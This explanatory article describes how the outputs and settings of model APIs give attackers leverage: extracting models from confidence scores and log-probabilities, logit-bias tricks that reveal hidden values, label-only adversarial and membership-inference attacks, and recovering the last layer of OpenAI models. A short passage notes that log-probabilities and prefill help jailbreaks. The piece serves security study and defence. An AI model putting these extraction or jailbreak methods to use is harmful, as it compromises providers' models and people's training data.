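# How the outputs and settings of model APIs become attacker capabilities

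## What a model API returns and what callers can set

Most people and companies that use a large language model have no copy of it. They reach it through an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send requests to the provider's servers and receive answers. A request contains a prompt and usually some settings. The answer contains text and sometimes numbers, such as the probabilities the model assigned to that text. The provider decides which settings to accept and which numbers to return. These decisions affect security because a caller who can read or set more can also learn more about the model, or steer it further than the provider intended. Customers use the same features for ordinary work, such as checking a model's confidence in a classification.

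Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, reviewed 120 studies of the security of hosted language models. They place decisions about what an API returns and what callers can set in an "interface" layer, the gateway that identifies callers, enforces limits, returns tokens and optional probabilities, and bills for use. In their account, this layer determines how much an adversary can observe and is also the customer's only view of what the provider actually served.

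### How a hosted model produces one token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, word fragments or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. It writes an answer one token at a time, and each new token joins the input for the next. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, write the calculation for one token as

f(p) = softmax(W · g(p))

Here p is the prompt and g(p) is an internal vector, a list of numbers that summarizes the prompt. The length of that list is the hidden dimension. W is the output projection matrix, the model's last layer, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying W by the internal vector gives each token a raw score, called a logit. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden dimension. For example, Meta's first LLaMA models had 32,000 tokens and hidden dimensions between 4,096 and 8,192.

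A toy case shows the arithmetic. A prompt contains a restaurant review and asks whether it is positive, mixed or negative. Suppose that only those three tokens can follow, that the hidden dimension is 2, and that the internal vector is (1, 2). If the rows of W are (1, 1) for "positive", (0, 1) for "mixed" and (2, −1) for "negative", the logits are

- positive: (1 × 1) + (1 × 2) = 3
- mixed: (0 × 1) + (1 × 2) = 2
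- negative: (2 × 1) + (−1 × 2) = 0

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which here is 28.47. "Positive" gets 70.5%, "mixed" 25.9% and "negative" 3.5%. The server then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process.

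The caller of a model API always supplies the prompt. Some providers also let the caller write the beginning of the answer, alter the logits before the softmax, or change how the next token is sampled. The provider can return only the sampled token or include some of the logits or probabilities used to choose it.

### What the caller can read

The least a provider can return is a label, which is the chosen class or, for a language model, the chosen text. In the example, the caller sees only "positive". A confidence score adds the probability of that choice, 70.5%. Older prediction services, which sorted images or customer records into classes, often returned such scores for every class.

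Language model APIs usually report probabilities as natural logarithms, called log-probabilities or logprobs. A logprob is zero for a certainty and becomes more negative as a token becomes less likely. The three logprobs in the example are −0.349, −1.349 and −3.349. Each is the token's logit minus 3.349, the logarithm of the softmax total. Because the same constant is subtracted from every logit, the gap between "positive" and "negative" is 3 on either scale. Zhang, Rando and colleagues build an attack on this relation between logprobs and logits in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*.

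Log-probabilities don't reveal the constant. Logits of 13, 12 and 10 would produce the same probabilities as 3, 2 and 0, so even a complete list of log-probabilities gives the caller only the differences between the tokens' logits, not their absolute level. Full logits would give both. Carlini and colleagues knew of no production model whose API returned full logits, and analysed that case mainly as a step towards attacks on real services.

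A complete list for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would also be long. Providers that return log-probabilities therefore return only those of the K most likely tokens, known as the top K. With K = 2, the caller in the example sees the values for "positive" and "mixed" but not for "negative".

Reasoning text and response time fall outside this sequence. Many recent models write out reasoning before they answer, and a provider can return that text, summarise it or withhold it. Response time can also carry information, though Carlini and colleagues exclude it from their analysis. *Bits Leaked per Query*, a 2025 paper, applies the same measure to answer tokens, reasoning tokens and logits, which is the mutual information between what the caller observes and the fact the attacker wants to learn. By that measure, a bare label from three options can carry at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits per query.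 A log-probability with several decimal places can carry far more, although how much of it helps depends on what the attacker wants to learn.

### What the caller can set

Sampling controls change how the server draws the next token. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) describes the usual order of operations. The server first divides every logit by the temperature and applies the softmax. It then sets the probability of every token outside a selected group to zero and rescales the rest so they sum to one.

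A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities in the example unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 doubles every gap between logits and raises the probability of "positive" to 87.9%, while a temperature of 2 halves the gaps and lowers it to 54.7%. As the temperature approaches zero, the server takes the most likely token every time.

Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. With k = 2, "negative" becomes impossible, and "positive" and "mixed" rise to 73.1% and 26.9%. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities together reach p. At p = 0.9 that group is again "positive" and "mixed", and at p = 0.7 it is "positive" alone. Top-k sampling, a setting that restricts what the model can write, is easily confused with top-K log-probabilities, an output that restricts what the caller can see.

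Logit bias works one step earlier. The caller names a token and a number, and the server adds that number to the token's logit before the softmax. Adding 4 to "negative" changes the logits to 3, 2 and 4 and raises the probability of "negative" from 3.5% to 66.5%. When Carlini and colleagues studied OpenAI's API, it accepted biases between −100 and 100 on up to 300 tokens per request. In practice, a value near −100 bans a token and a value near 100 forces it. A customer might use this to restrict a classifier's answers to the three permitted words.

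Prefill is text that the caller writes as the start of the model's answer, which the model then continues. Anthropic offered it for its Claude models and later withdrew it. If the caller starts the answer with "The long wait spoiled the meal, so the review is", the model processes those words as part of its answer and computes a new internal vector, say (2, 0). The logits become 2, 0 and 4, and "negative" now has a probability of 86.7%. The result resembles that of the logit bias, but a bias moves only the chosen logits, by a known amount, and leaves the rest of the calculation unchanged. A prefill changes the internal vector and therefore every logit, by amounts the caller cannot work out in advance.

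The table lists levels of what an API returns and what callers can set. The output levels run from least access to most, while the setting levels are ordered more loosely.

| Side | Level of access | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Label only | "positive" |
| Read | Label and confidence score | "positive", 70.5% |
| Read | Top-K log-probabilities (K = 2) | positive −0.349, mixed −1.349 |
| Read | All log-probabilities | −0.349, −1.349, −3.349 |
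| Read | All logits | 3, 2, 0 |
| Set | Prompt only | The review and the question |
| Set | Sampling controls | Temperature 2 moves "negative" from 3.5% to 12.2% |
| Set | Logit bias | +4 on "negative" moves it to 66.5% |
| Set | Prefill | A suggestive opening moves "negative" to 86.7% |

Model APIs differ in whether they return probabilities and whether they let callers control sampling. Among the APIs that Liu and colleagues compared, OpenAI's GPT-5 offered neither, and Anthropic's Claude offered only sampling control. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini offered both. Azure returned the top 5 probabilities, and the other two returned the top 20.

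### Why the levels do not form a single ladder

A setting can expose a number that the provider meant to hide, so the services that return the least are not necessarily the safest.

Take the service that returns the top 2 log-probabilities. The caller cannot see "negative", which ranks third. If the service also accepts logit bias, the caller adds 4 to "negative" and sends the same prompt again. The top 2 are now "negative" at −0.408 and "positive" at −1.408, a gap of 1 in favour of "negative". Subtracting the 4 that the caller added leaves −3, which is exactly the original gap between the two logits. Repeating this for other tokens reveals the whole list, one hidden value after another. Carlini and colleagues treat the two features as a single query for this reason:

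O(p, b) = TopK(log softmax(W · g(p) + b))

where b is the list of biases. From answers of this form they recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models.

Even if an API returns no log-probabilities, a caller who can set logit bias can still measure the difference between two labels' log-probabilities, though this takes more requests. At temperature zero, the example service answers "positive". It gives the same answer when the caller adds 2.9 to the logit for "negative", but switches to "negative" when the caller adds 3.1. The caller can tell from the labels alone that the difference is close to 3. By halving the remaining range with each query, the caller can narrow a difference between 0 and 100 to about a tenth of a point in ten queries.

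A caller can also get some of the same information by repeating the prompt. In 1,000 requests at temperature 1, about 705 answers will read "positive" and about 35 "negative", and the logarithm of that ratio is again roughly 3. The estimate is noisy, and the method is impractical for rare tokens, because a token with a probability of one in a million appears about once in a million requests. Raising the temperature to 2 helps because "negative" then appears about 122 times in 1,000, and the caller can correct for the change in temperature.

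Which of two services is more exposed can therefore depend on what the attacker wants and how many requests the provider allows. For example, a service that returns the top 5 log-probabilities and accepts only a prompt reveals more per request than one that returns only text and accepts logit bias. However, it reveals information only about the most likely tokens, while logit bias lets the caller target any token.

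### What attackers want

In model extraction, an attacker queries a model to recover its parameters or build a working copy of its behaviour. Carlini and colleagues distinguish two standards of success. A copy has accuracy if it performs as well as the original on some task, and fidelity if it gives nearly the same output on every input. Recovering parameters helps achieve fidelity, and for production-scale language models it has so far depended on numerical outputs. Text is enough to copy behaviour through distillation, in which the attacker collects the model's answers and trains another model on them.

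Other attackers want the model to make a mistake. To get past a spam filter or a fraud detector, they look for a small change to the input that produces the wrong class. Confidence scores make this search easier. If rewording one sentence of the restaurant review lowers the score for "positive" from 70.5% to 64%, the attacker can see that the change helped, which the label alone would not show because it is still "positive".

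Attackers may also target private information, either the system prompt, which is the hidden instructions a developer places before each conversation, or material from the training data. The literature on training data distinguishes membership inference, which means determining whether the developer trained on a given record, from extraction, which means getting the model to write the record out. Liu and colleagues prove that protection against one does not guarantee protection against the other. For example, a model may be so likely to produce a passage from a famous book, with or without one particular copy in its training set, that its output is weak evidence of whether that copy was included, yet printing the passage may still infringe copyright. To measure an API's extraction risk, they propose a standard that a service meets if every caller needs at least 2^b requests on average to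 obtain any protected run of l tokens, which is about a million requests when b = 20. Sampling settings directly affect this number because they change how often an unlikely continuation appears.

Finally, an attacker may want to jailbreak the model, which means getting it to do something its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker may use log-probabilities only to check whether a new wording of the request has brought the model closer to complying. A prefill can supply the first words of a compliant response.

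### How security frameworks treat these features

The most specific public advice comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a nonprofit whose lists of common software risks many security teams use. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, the tenth entry in its 2025 list for language model applications, advises operators to "restrict or obfuscate the exposure of logit_bias and logprobs in API responses". The entry includes model extraction and the training of a functional copy among its risks, and cites the attack by Carlini and colleagues. The quoted wording is slightly inaccurate, because callers set logit bias in the request. An operator who applies the advice only to outputs could remove the log-probabilities but still accept logit bias, and so remain vulnerable to the flip test described above.

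OWASP (2026) released a newer list, its current edition, on August 3. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), Unbounded Consumption rose from tenth place to sixth, and OWASP refocused the entry on how an attacker can trigger expensive computation while spending almost nothing. Ramdan (2025), in *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide updated in November 2026, still includes model cloning through repeated queries in the entry. Both summaries list rate limits, spending caps and similar volume limits as remedies, and neither mentions log-probabilities or logit bias. Volume limits do affect extraction, since nearly every substitute for a missing output requires extra requests, but they do little against an attack that needs only a few.

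OWASP also maintains a separate guide, the AI Exchange. Its chapter on attacks through a model's inputs, *2. Input threats*, includes a control named "obscure confidence" because many attacks rely on detailed output. According to the chapter, hiding output helps little if the attacker can practise on the same model or a similar one elsewhere. In the chapter's example of rate limiting, an attack that needs 10,000 interactions takes about a week at one per minute.

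MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques used against AI systems, is broader. Its entry on exfiltration through an inference API, reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Exfiltration via AI Inference API*, covers both leaks about training data and extraction of the model. This grouping is useful for classifying an incident but less useful for deciding whether to return five log-probabilities or twenty. Invicti reports that the 2026 OWASP list maps its risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and both the AI Risk Management Framework and AI 600-1 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The nine do not include AI 100-2, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

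The review by Zhou and colleagues comes closest to treating access as a design choice. They conclude that the interface directly determines whether a model stays confidential, and they cite the restrictions that providers imposed after researchers exploited log-probabilities and logit bias. Their table lists the access that each of 25 attack classes needs. An ordinary caller, with no inside position and no control over training, can attempt 14 of them. Only two of those, extraction of the model's weights and membership inference, require log-probabilities. Most of the others need only text, so providers should not expect too much from hiding log-probabilities. But for these callers the table records only the outputs they read and not the settings they choose, so it omits logit bias and prefill. Access to either one may make an attack that is possible with text alone much easier.

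## Class labels and confidence scores in prediction services, 2016 to 2021

Before chat models, companies rented out much simpler models through prediction services, and researchers used these services to measure how much confidence scores help an attacker. A customer uploaded a table of past cases, such as loan applicants and whether they repaid. The service trained a model on the table and then predicted the class of any new case the customer sent. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, found that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned precise confidence scores with the class. Google and BigML also let customers charge other people for predictions, which gave those people a reason to copy a model instead of paying for it.

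Between 2016 and 2021, researchers copied the models behind prediction services, caused them to misclassify inputs, and identified records in their training data. They did this first with confidence scores and later with class labels alone. Withholding the scores usually increased the number of queries an attack needed, often by a factor of 50 or more, but rarely prevented the attack.

### Copying a model from its scores

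Tramèr and colleagues trained models in their own accounts and attacked them only through the prediction interface. On Amazon's service, they copied a handwritten-digit classifier with 650 queries and an income-prediction model with 1,485 queries, which cost 15 cents. On BigML, they copied a credit-risk model with 1,150 queries and a model built from a survey on steak preferences with 4,013. Each copy gave the same answer as the original on every input they tested.

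The Amazon models used logistic regression. With two classes, this method multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to a constant called the intercept, and converts the total into p, the probability of the positive class. The total is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so anyone who sees p can calculate it. Each answer therefore gives a linear equation in the unknown weights and intercept. A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for them.

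With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, the attacker needs three queries:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.731 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.953 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |

At (0, 0) the weights have no effect, so the intercept is 1. Raising x₁ by one adds 2 to the log-odds, and raising x₂ by one subtracts 1. The weights are therefore 2 and −1, which gives the attacker the whole model, log-odds = 1 + 2x₁ − x₂. The number of queries depends only on the number of inputs, regardless of how much data the owner paid to collect. On the two-class datasets that Tramèr and colleagues tested, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most.

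Neural networks give nonlinear equations, but an attacker can solve them numerically. For networks with 20 hidden units, an average of 5,410 queries produced copies that matched the original on more than 99.9% of inputs.

Decision trees required a different method because a tree sorts each case into one of several end points, called leaves, and gives every case in a leaf the same class and score. The attacker uses that pair to identify the leaf, then changes one input at a time and checks when the pair changes to find where the tree splits. BigML also accepted cases with missing values and answered them from partway down the tree, which let the attacker reconstruct the tree from the top down. For a tree with 318 leaves, this reduced the number of queries from 101,057 to 29,609.

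A copy of a model can also let an attacker carry out other attacks with fewer queries to the service. An earlier method needed about 20,600 queries per person to reconstruct recognizable faces from a face-recognition model's training data, or roughly 800,000 for all 40 people. Tramèr and colleagues copied the model with 41,216 queries, then reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy without contacting the service again.

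### What rounding and bare labels cost the attacker

If the service in the two-input example rounds to two decimals, it returns 0.73, 0.95 and 0.50. The log-odds become 0.99, 2.94 and 0, and the attacker's copy has an intercept of 0.99 and weights of 1.95 and −0.99. The largest error in these three values is 2.5%, and the copy classifies inputs differently from the original only when they are close to the boundary between the classes.

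Rounding causes more error in the log-odds when the model is confident. When probabilities are rounded to two decimal places, every value between 0.945 and 0.955 becomes 0.95, so the log-odds could be anywhere from 2.84 to 3.06. Around 0.5, the range is only 0.04. An attacker can avoid much of the error by choosing inputs the model is unsure about, or reduce it by sending more queries than there are unknowns.

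Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding confidence scores to four or five decimals did not hinder copying multiclass logistic regressions, and BigML already returned only five. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, but it still did far better than one that used only class labels. Decision trees were more sensitive because the attack tells leaves apart by their confidence scores, and rounding can make two leaves' scores identical. For most of the classification trees, rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack.

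Removing the score withholds much more information than rounding it. With two classes, a label alone carries at most one bit, whereas a probability rounded to two decimals can take 101 values and carry up to 6.7 bits. An attacker who sees only labels must search for the points where the label changes. The example model labels (0, 0) positive and (0, 2) negative. Halving the gap between them 11 times locates the change, at x₂ = 1, to within a thousandth. Ten halvings between (0, 0) and (−1, 0) locate another change at x₁ = −0.5. The line through these two points is the boundary, and finding it takes about two dozen queries instead of three.

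Even then the attacker does not have the weights. Labels alone are enough to copy a logistic regression's decisions, but not its scores. For example, a model with log-odds of 10 + 20x₁ − 10x₂ has the same boundary and gives the same labels, but with far higher confidence.

In Tramèr and colleagues' tests, a boundary search of this type took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as the attack with scores. An attacker could get a copy that agreed with the original model on 99% of inputs with 827 queries, by repeatedly training a rough copy and querying the inputs it classified with the least confidence. For models with more than two classes, the average rose from 260 queries with scores to 26,000 without them.

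Neural networks were harder to copy from labels alone, taking an average of 108,200 queries per network to produce copies that matched the original on about 99% of test cases. Tramèr and colleagues were unsure whether spending more on queries would still be cheaper than paying for predictions. Withholding scores may therefore remove the motive for someone who only wants free predictions, but someone trying to get past a fraud detector may accept the extra cost.

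### Searching for an input the model gets wrong

An attacker can fool a model without copying all of it. An adversarial example is an input altered just enough that the model assigns it the wrong class. Most early measurements of these examples come from image classifiers.

With confidence scores, an attacker can use finite differences, raising one pixel value slightly, lowering it slightly, and comparing the two scores to estimate the slope, which shows which way to change the value. According to *ZOO* (2017), a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so measuring each once takes 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of such rounds. The ZOO method avoids this by adjusting 128 values at a time within a coarse 32-by-32 pattern, which it then enlarges to cover the image. It changed the predicted class of 88.9% of the test images on Inception-v3, a standard classifier,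 using at most 192,000 slope measurements per image.

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues reduced the number of queries an attack needed by shifting all the pixels at once in random directions, then combining the directions according to the scores they produced. Later searches for jailbreaks of chat models used the same principle, with log-probabilities as the score.

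"Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information" (2018) tested attacks on Inception-v3 at three levels of access: the attacker saw all the class scores, only the top class and its score, or only the top class. In each test, the attacker had to make the model return a randomly chosen class without changing any pixel by more than 5% of its range. When the attacker sees only the top class and its score, the model initially returns no score for the chosen class. The attack therefore starts from an image that belongs to the chosen class and gradually blends in the original image, keeping the chosen class on top throughout. When the score is also missing, the attacker estimates a substitute by adding random noise to the image many times and counting how often the model still returns the chosen class.

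The illustrative costs below use the price that Ilyas and colleagues quote for the image service Clarifai (at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500). The illustrative times use the limit of 1,800 requests a minute that Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) quote for Google's vision service in *HopSkipJumpAttack*.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Cost per image | Time per image |
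|---|---|---|---|---|
| All class probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 | $22 | 6 minutes |
| Top class and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $113 | 28 minutes |
| Top class only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,500 | 25 hours |

Hiding every score but one multiplied the number of queries an attack needed by about four, and hiding the last score multiplied it by another 54. The label-only figure comes from 100 images and the others from 1,000, but the gap is too large for the difference in sample size to matter much.

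The attack also worked on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service. It returned a varying number of labels with scores that did not add up to one, and Google had not published the full set of labels. Ilyas and colleagues still produced a picture that looks like a group of skiers but that the service labelled "dog" with a score of 91%. They allowed twice the pixel change of the main test.

Label-only attacks soon needed fewer queries than the Boundary Attack, which was introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017). The Boundary Attack starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, such as random noise. It takes small random steps and keeps those that bring the image closer to the original while the label stays wrong. Finding the smallest change it could took about 1.2 million queries per image on one standard network, but finding a change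 that people would hardly notice took far fewer. In one example, after about 10,000 queries, the picture was plainly a cat to a human viewer, but the model still labelled it a Dalmatian.

Brendel and colleagues also tried the attack on two Clarifai models, which recognized brands and celebrities. Clarifai returned names with confidence scores, but the attack used only the names. It succeeded on the handful of images they show, although some needed slightly visible noise.

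HopSkipJump, the method of Chen and colleagues, also uses information from failed steps, which the Boundary Attack discards. It first moves to a point on the boundary by bisection, as in the two-input example. There it tries at least 100 tiny random shifts and records which ones give the wrong label. This would fail far from the boundary, because all the shifts would return the same label. Averaging the shifts, with a plus sign for a wrong label and a minus sign for a right one, gives a good estimate of the direction that leads most quickly into the misclassified region. The attack takes a step in that direction, bisects toward the original image to return to the boundary, and repeats.

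In one comparison on small images, HopSkipJump kept every pixel within about 3% of its original value for 70% of images after 1,000 queries. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to match that. On larger photographs, HopSkipJump needed 10,000 to 15,000 queries to produce changes about as small as those from attacks with full access to the model. This comparison favored HopSkipJump, which only had to cause some error, while the attacks with full access had to produce a chosen class. When Chen and colleagues gave HopSkipJump the harder task, its changes were still larger than those of the full-access attacks after 25,000 queries.

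An attacker who has similar models may need very few answers from the service. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) describes an attack that used 20 other image classifiers as stand-ins for Google Cloud Vision. The attack changed the service's top label for 91 of 100 images, with an average of 2.9 queries per image. Hiding scores or limiting queries offers little protection against an attack like this.

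### Spam scores in Proofpoint's email headers

Scores can also reach people who are not customers. Proofpoint, an email security company, added a header with spam-scoring details to the messages its filter processed. The sender would not normally see this header, but if a message was addressed to a nonexistent recipient, a mail server behind the filter could bounce it back with the header attached. An outsider could send test messages to invalid addresses and collect a score for each one.

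The vulnerability database dbugs credits Nick Landers and Will Pearce with reporting the problem (*PT-2020-10610*, 2020; *Will Pearce*). *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), NIST's official entry for the vulnerability, describes how an attacker could use the collected scores to train a copy of the filter's classifier. The attacker could then study the copy to learn what earns a favourable score and write malicious emails accordingly.

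In *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint rated the severity low, at 3.7 out of 10. The copied score was an intermediate score that the product did not use directly to block spam. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also ran a newer engine that adjusted its scoring in real time for each recipient. These objections concern how much of the filter a copy would capture and how long it would stay useful, not whether the scores leaked. Neither Proofpoint nor NIST reports that anyone used the method to deliver malicious email.

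Proofpoint's main recommendation was to reject messages to invalid addresses at the filter, so that bounce messages would not expose the header. Customers could also remove the header entirely, which would not affect filtering but would prevent them from seeing the scores in their other systems. Rejecting the messages at the filter hides the scores from outsiders while keeping them available to customers. A prediction service cannot hide scores from attackers as easily, because its attackers are also customers.

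### Finding out who was in the training data

Membership inference uses confidence scores to infer whether a record was in a model's training data. Models tend to be more confident about records they trained on, so unusually high confidence suggests membership. This can be damaging when membership itself is sensitive. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) give the example of a model that predicts how cancer patients respond to a drug. Anyone who learns that a person's record was used to train the model also learns that the person has cancer.

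In *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Shokri and colleagues carried out the first such attack on machine learning models, including models on Google's and Amazon's prediction services. They trained "shadow" models to imitate the target. Since they knew which records each shadow model was trained on, they could train another model to tell records in the target's training data from other records by the confidence scores alone. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) later found that a simple threshold came close to the accuracy of this procedure. It also linked the leak to overfitting, a model's tendency to do better on its training data than on new data.

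These membership inference attacks often wrongly identify records as training data. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) repeated the shadow-model attack on one dataset, and only about 67% of the records the attack identified as members were in the training data.

One defence is to return only the label. Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed that an attacker can then use a record's distance from the decision boundary in place of its confidence score. The two are equivalent in logistic regression, where the distance is the log-odds divided by the length of the weight vector. That length is √5, about 2.24, in the two-input example, so the point (0, 0), with log-odds of 1, lies 0.45 from the boundary, and (1, 0), with log-odds of 3, lies 1.34 away. Neural networks do not follow this rule exactly, but distance is still a usable proxy for confidence, and an attacker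 can measure it from labels with HopSkipJump.

On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes, the distance attack distinguished members from non-members with 88.0% accuracy, compared with 88.1% for the score-based attack. In a similar test, matching the score-based attack took about 2,500 queries per record, costing around 25 cents, whereas the score-based attack needs only one query.

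These figures should be interpreted cautiously because the CIFAR-100 model was badly overfitted. A much cruder attack sends one query and guesses that a record was in the training data if the model classifies it correctly. Its expected accuracy is ½ + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2. It reached 83.5% here, which implies that the model was 67 percentage points more accurate on its training data than on new data. An attacker could therefore have learned most of the same information from a single label. On a census dataset with little overfitting, a label-only attack that added random noise to the record reached 58.7%, no better than the one-query attack. The score-based attack reached only 59.9%.

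Average accuracy is also a poor measure of whether an attacker can be sure about any one person. *OSLO* (2024) notes that earlier label-only attacks need many queries and identify few training-set members when the attacker can accept only a few false positives. Hiding confidence scores may give more protection by this stricter measure than the 2020 averages suggest.

### Adding noise to the scores

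Some researchers tried to keep the scores but remove what they revealed about membership in the training data. MemGuard, the best-known method, alters the scores and leaves the predicted label unchanged. On a dataset of Texas hospital records, it reduced the accuracy of the score-based attack from 84.0% to 50.0%, the level of random guessing. The label-only attack of Choquette-Choo and colleagues was 80.3% accurate with or without MemGuard, because it relies only on the predicted labels.

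According to the survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021), Song and Mittal tested MemGuard, a defense that alters confidence scores, with simpler attacks based on measures of the model's output and found that the defended models still leaked membership information. Choquette-Choo and colleagues attribute MemGuard's earlier success to the fact that its developers tuned their attacks on undefended models, where high confidence is a sign of membership, and did not adjust them to the altered scores. Rounding the scores or returning fewer of them relies on the same kind of masking, so Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected neither to stop a label-only attack.

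They found that effective defences had to change the training. Strong regularization, which penalizes large weights, and differentially private training, which limits how far any single record can influence the model, both reduced the leak but made the model noticeably less accurate. Relaxing the privacy setting enough to recover the lost accuracy made the formal guarantee almost meaningless. The best compromise was to start with a model already trained on public data and apply private training only to the final stage.

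General improvements in training did not always make it harder to tell whether a record was in the training data. Training on shifted copies of each image raised one model's test accuracy from 49.7% to 58.7%, but it also made training records easier to identify for an attacker who sent shifted copies of a record and checked whether the predicted label stayed the same.

Differential privacy also does not stop an attacker from copying the model. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a training method that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. The resulting model reveals nothing about anyone's record, yet an attacker can recover it exactly from its scores.

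## Recovering the last layer of OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024

An attacker in 2016 could solve for a logistic regression because the whole model was one linear step followed by a fixed formula. A large language model has dozens of layers, most of them nonlinear, and no one has published a way to solve for all of them from outside. But its last layer is linear, and in early 2024 two groups independently used that fact to learn details of OpenAI's models that the company kept secret. Carlini and colleagues found the hidden dimension of five models and recovered the last layer of two of them. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta estimated the hidden dimension of the chat model gpt-3.5-turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024).

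The hidden dimension is a clue to a model's size, because models with a larger hidden dimension usually have more parameters. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and architecture from its 2023 report on the model, citing competition and safety.

### Why the answers reveal the hidden dimension

Consider a model with four tokens and a hidden dimension of 2. The rows of its output projection matrix W, one per token, are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Three prompts produce these internal vectors and logits:

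| Prompt | Internal vector | Logits of the four tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, −1 |
| Second | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 2 |
| Third | (2, −1) | 2, −1, 1, 3 |

An attacker who sees only the logits can notice that the third list equals the second minus the first, entry by entry. Some such relation is unavoidable here because the internal vectors have only two components, whereas three unrelated lists of four numbers would be very unlikely to have one. Once the model has produced two internal vectors that aren't multiples of each other, every other internal vector is a combination of those two. Multiplying by W preserves the combination, so the same relation holds among the logits. However many prompts the attacker sends, the responses all lie in a two-dimensional plane inside the four-dimensional space of possible logits.

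The general proof is short. Let h be the hidden dimension. Place the responses to n prompts side by side as the columns of a matrix Q, and the internal vectors as the columns of a matrix H. Each response is W times an internal vector, so

Q = W · H

Every column of Q is therefore a weighted sum of the h columns of W, so Q has at most h independent columns and its rank is at most h. The rank equals h if the internal vectors span all h dimensions and W has rank h. A W of rank h sends no nonzero vector to zero, so h independent internal vectors give h independent responses. Carlini and colleagues consider it very unlikely that a large trained model would violate either condition.

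An attacker who doesn't know h in advance only needs to keep sending new prompts until the responses stop adding independent directions. Finlayson and colleagues found that about 1,000 responses beyond that point were enough.

Computers round numbers, so real responses are never exact combinations of one another. The attacker therefore uses the singular value decomposition, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies and the amount of variation along each, called the singular value. For the three responses in the table, the singular values are 6.71, 3.87 and 0. Two are nonzero, so the hidden dimension is 2. With rounding, the zero would become a very small number, and the attacker would look for the largest ratio between one singular value and the next.

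On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the number of large singular values rose with each new prompt until it reached about 2,048 and then stayed there. To see this, an attacker normally needs logits only for some set of tokens, any set, that is somewhat larger than the hidden dimension, so finding the dimension costs much less than recovering the layer.

### From the dimension to the layer

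The same responses also determine W, apart from one ambiguity. Suppose the attacker in the small example keeps the first two responses as the columns of a matrix:

| Token | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | −1 | 2 |

This matrix is W multiplied by the two internal vectors, which the attacker cannot see, but it still works as a last layer. If the attacker assigns the third prompt the internal vector (−1, 1) instead of the true (2, −1), the matrix gives the correct logits of 2, −1, 1 and 3. More generally, W · G works for any invertible h-by-h matrix G, because multiplying it by the internal vectors G⁻¹ · g(p) gives the original logits.

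The attacker uses singular value decomposition to combine thousands of slightly inexact responses, collected in a matrix Q. The decomposition factors Q into U · Σ · Vᵀ, where U holds the directions, Σ the singular values and Vᵀ the weights that rebuild each response. Keeping only the h largest singular values gives U · Σ = W · G, which is the last layer W up to an unknown matrix G.

Carlini and colleagues proved that no analysis of the outputs can remove the ambiguity completely. A transformer's owner could change W and compensate in the earlier layers without changing any output. The unknown part is still small compared with what the attacker learns. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, for example, W has about 131 million entries and G about 17 million.

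The researchers tested the method on six open models, whose true weights they could check. They used those weights to find the G that best matched the recovered weights to the true ones, then measured the typical (root-mean-square) difference that remained.

| Model | True hidden dimension | Recovered dimension | Error in the recovered layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 | 0.0004 |
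| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 | 0.0006 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 | 0.00003 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00004 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00008 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 0.00005 |

A randomly initialized layer would have an error of about 0.02, roughly 30 to 700 times as large. The errors measure how accurately the responses determine W · G. An outside attacker could not carry out the alignment step, which requires the true weights, and so would not know which G applied.

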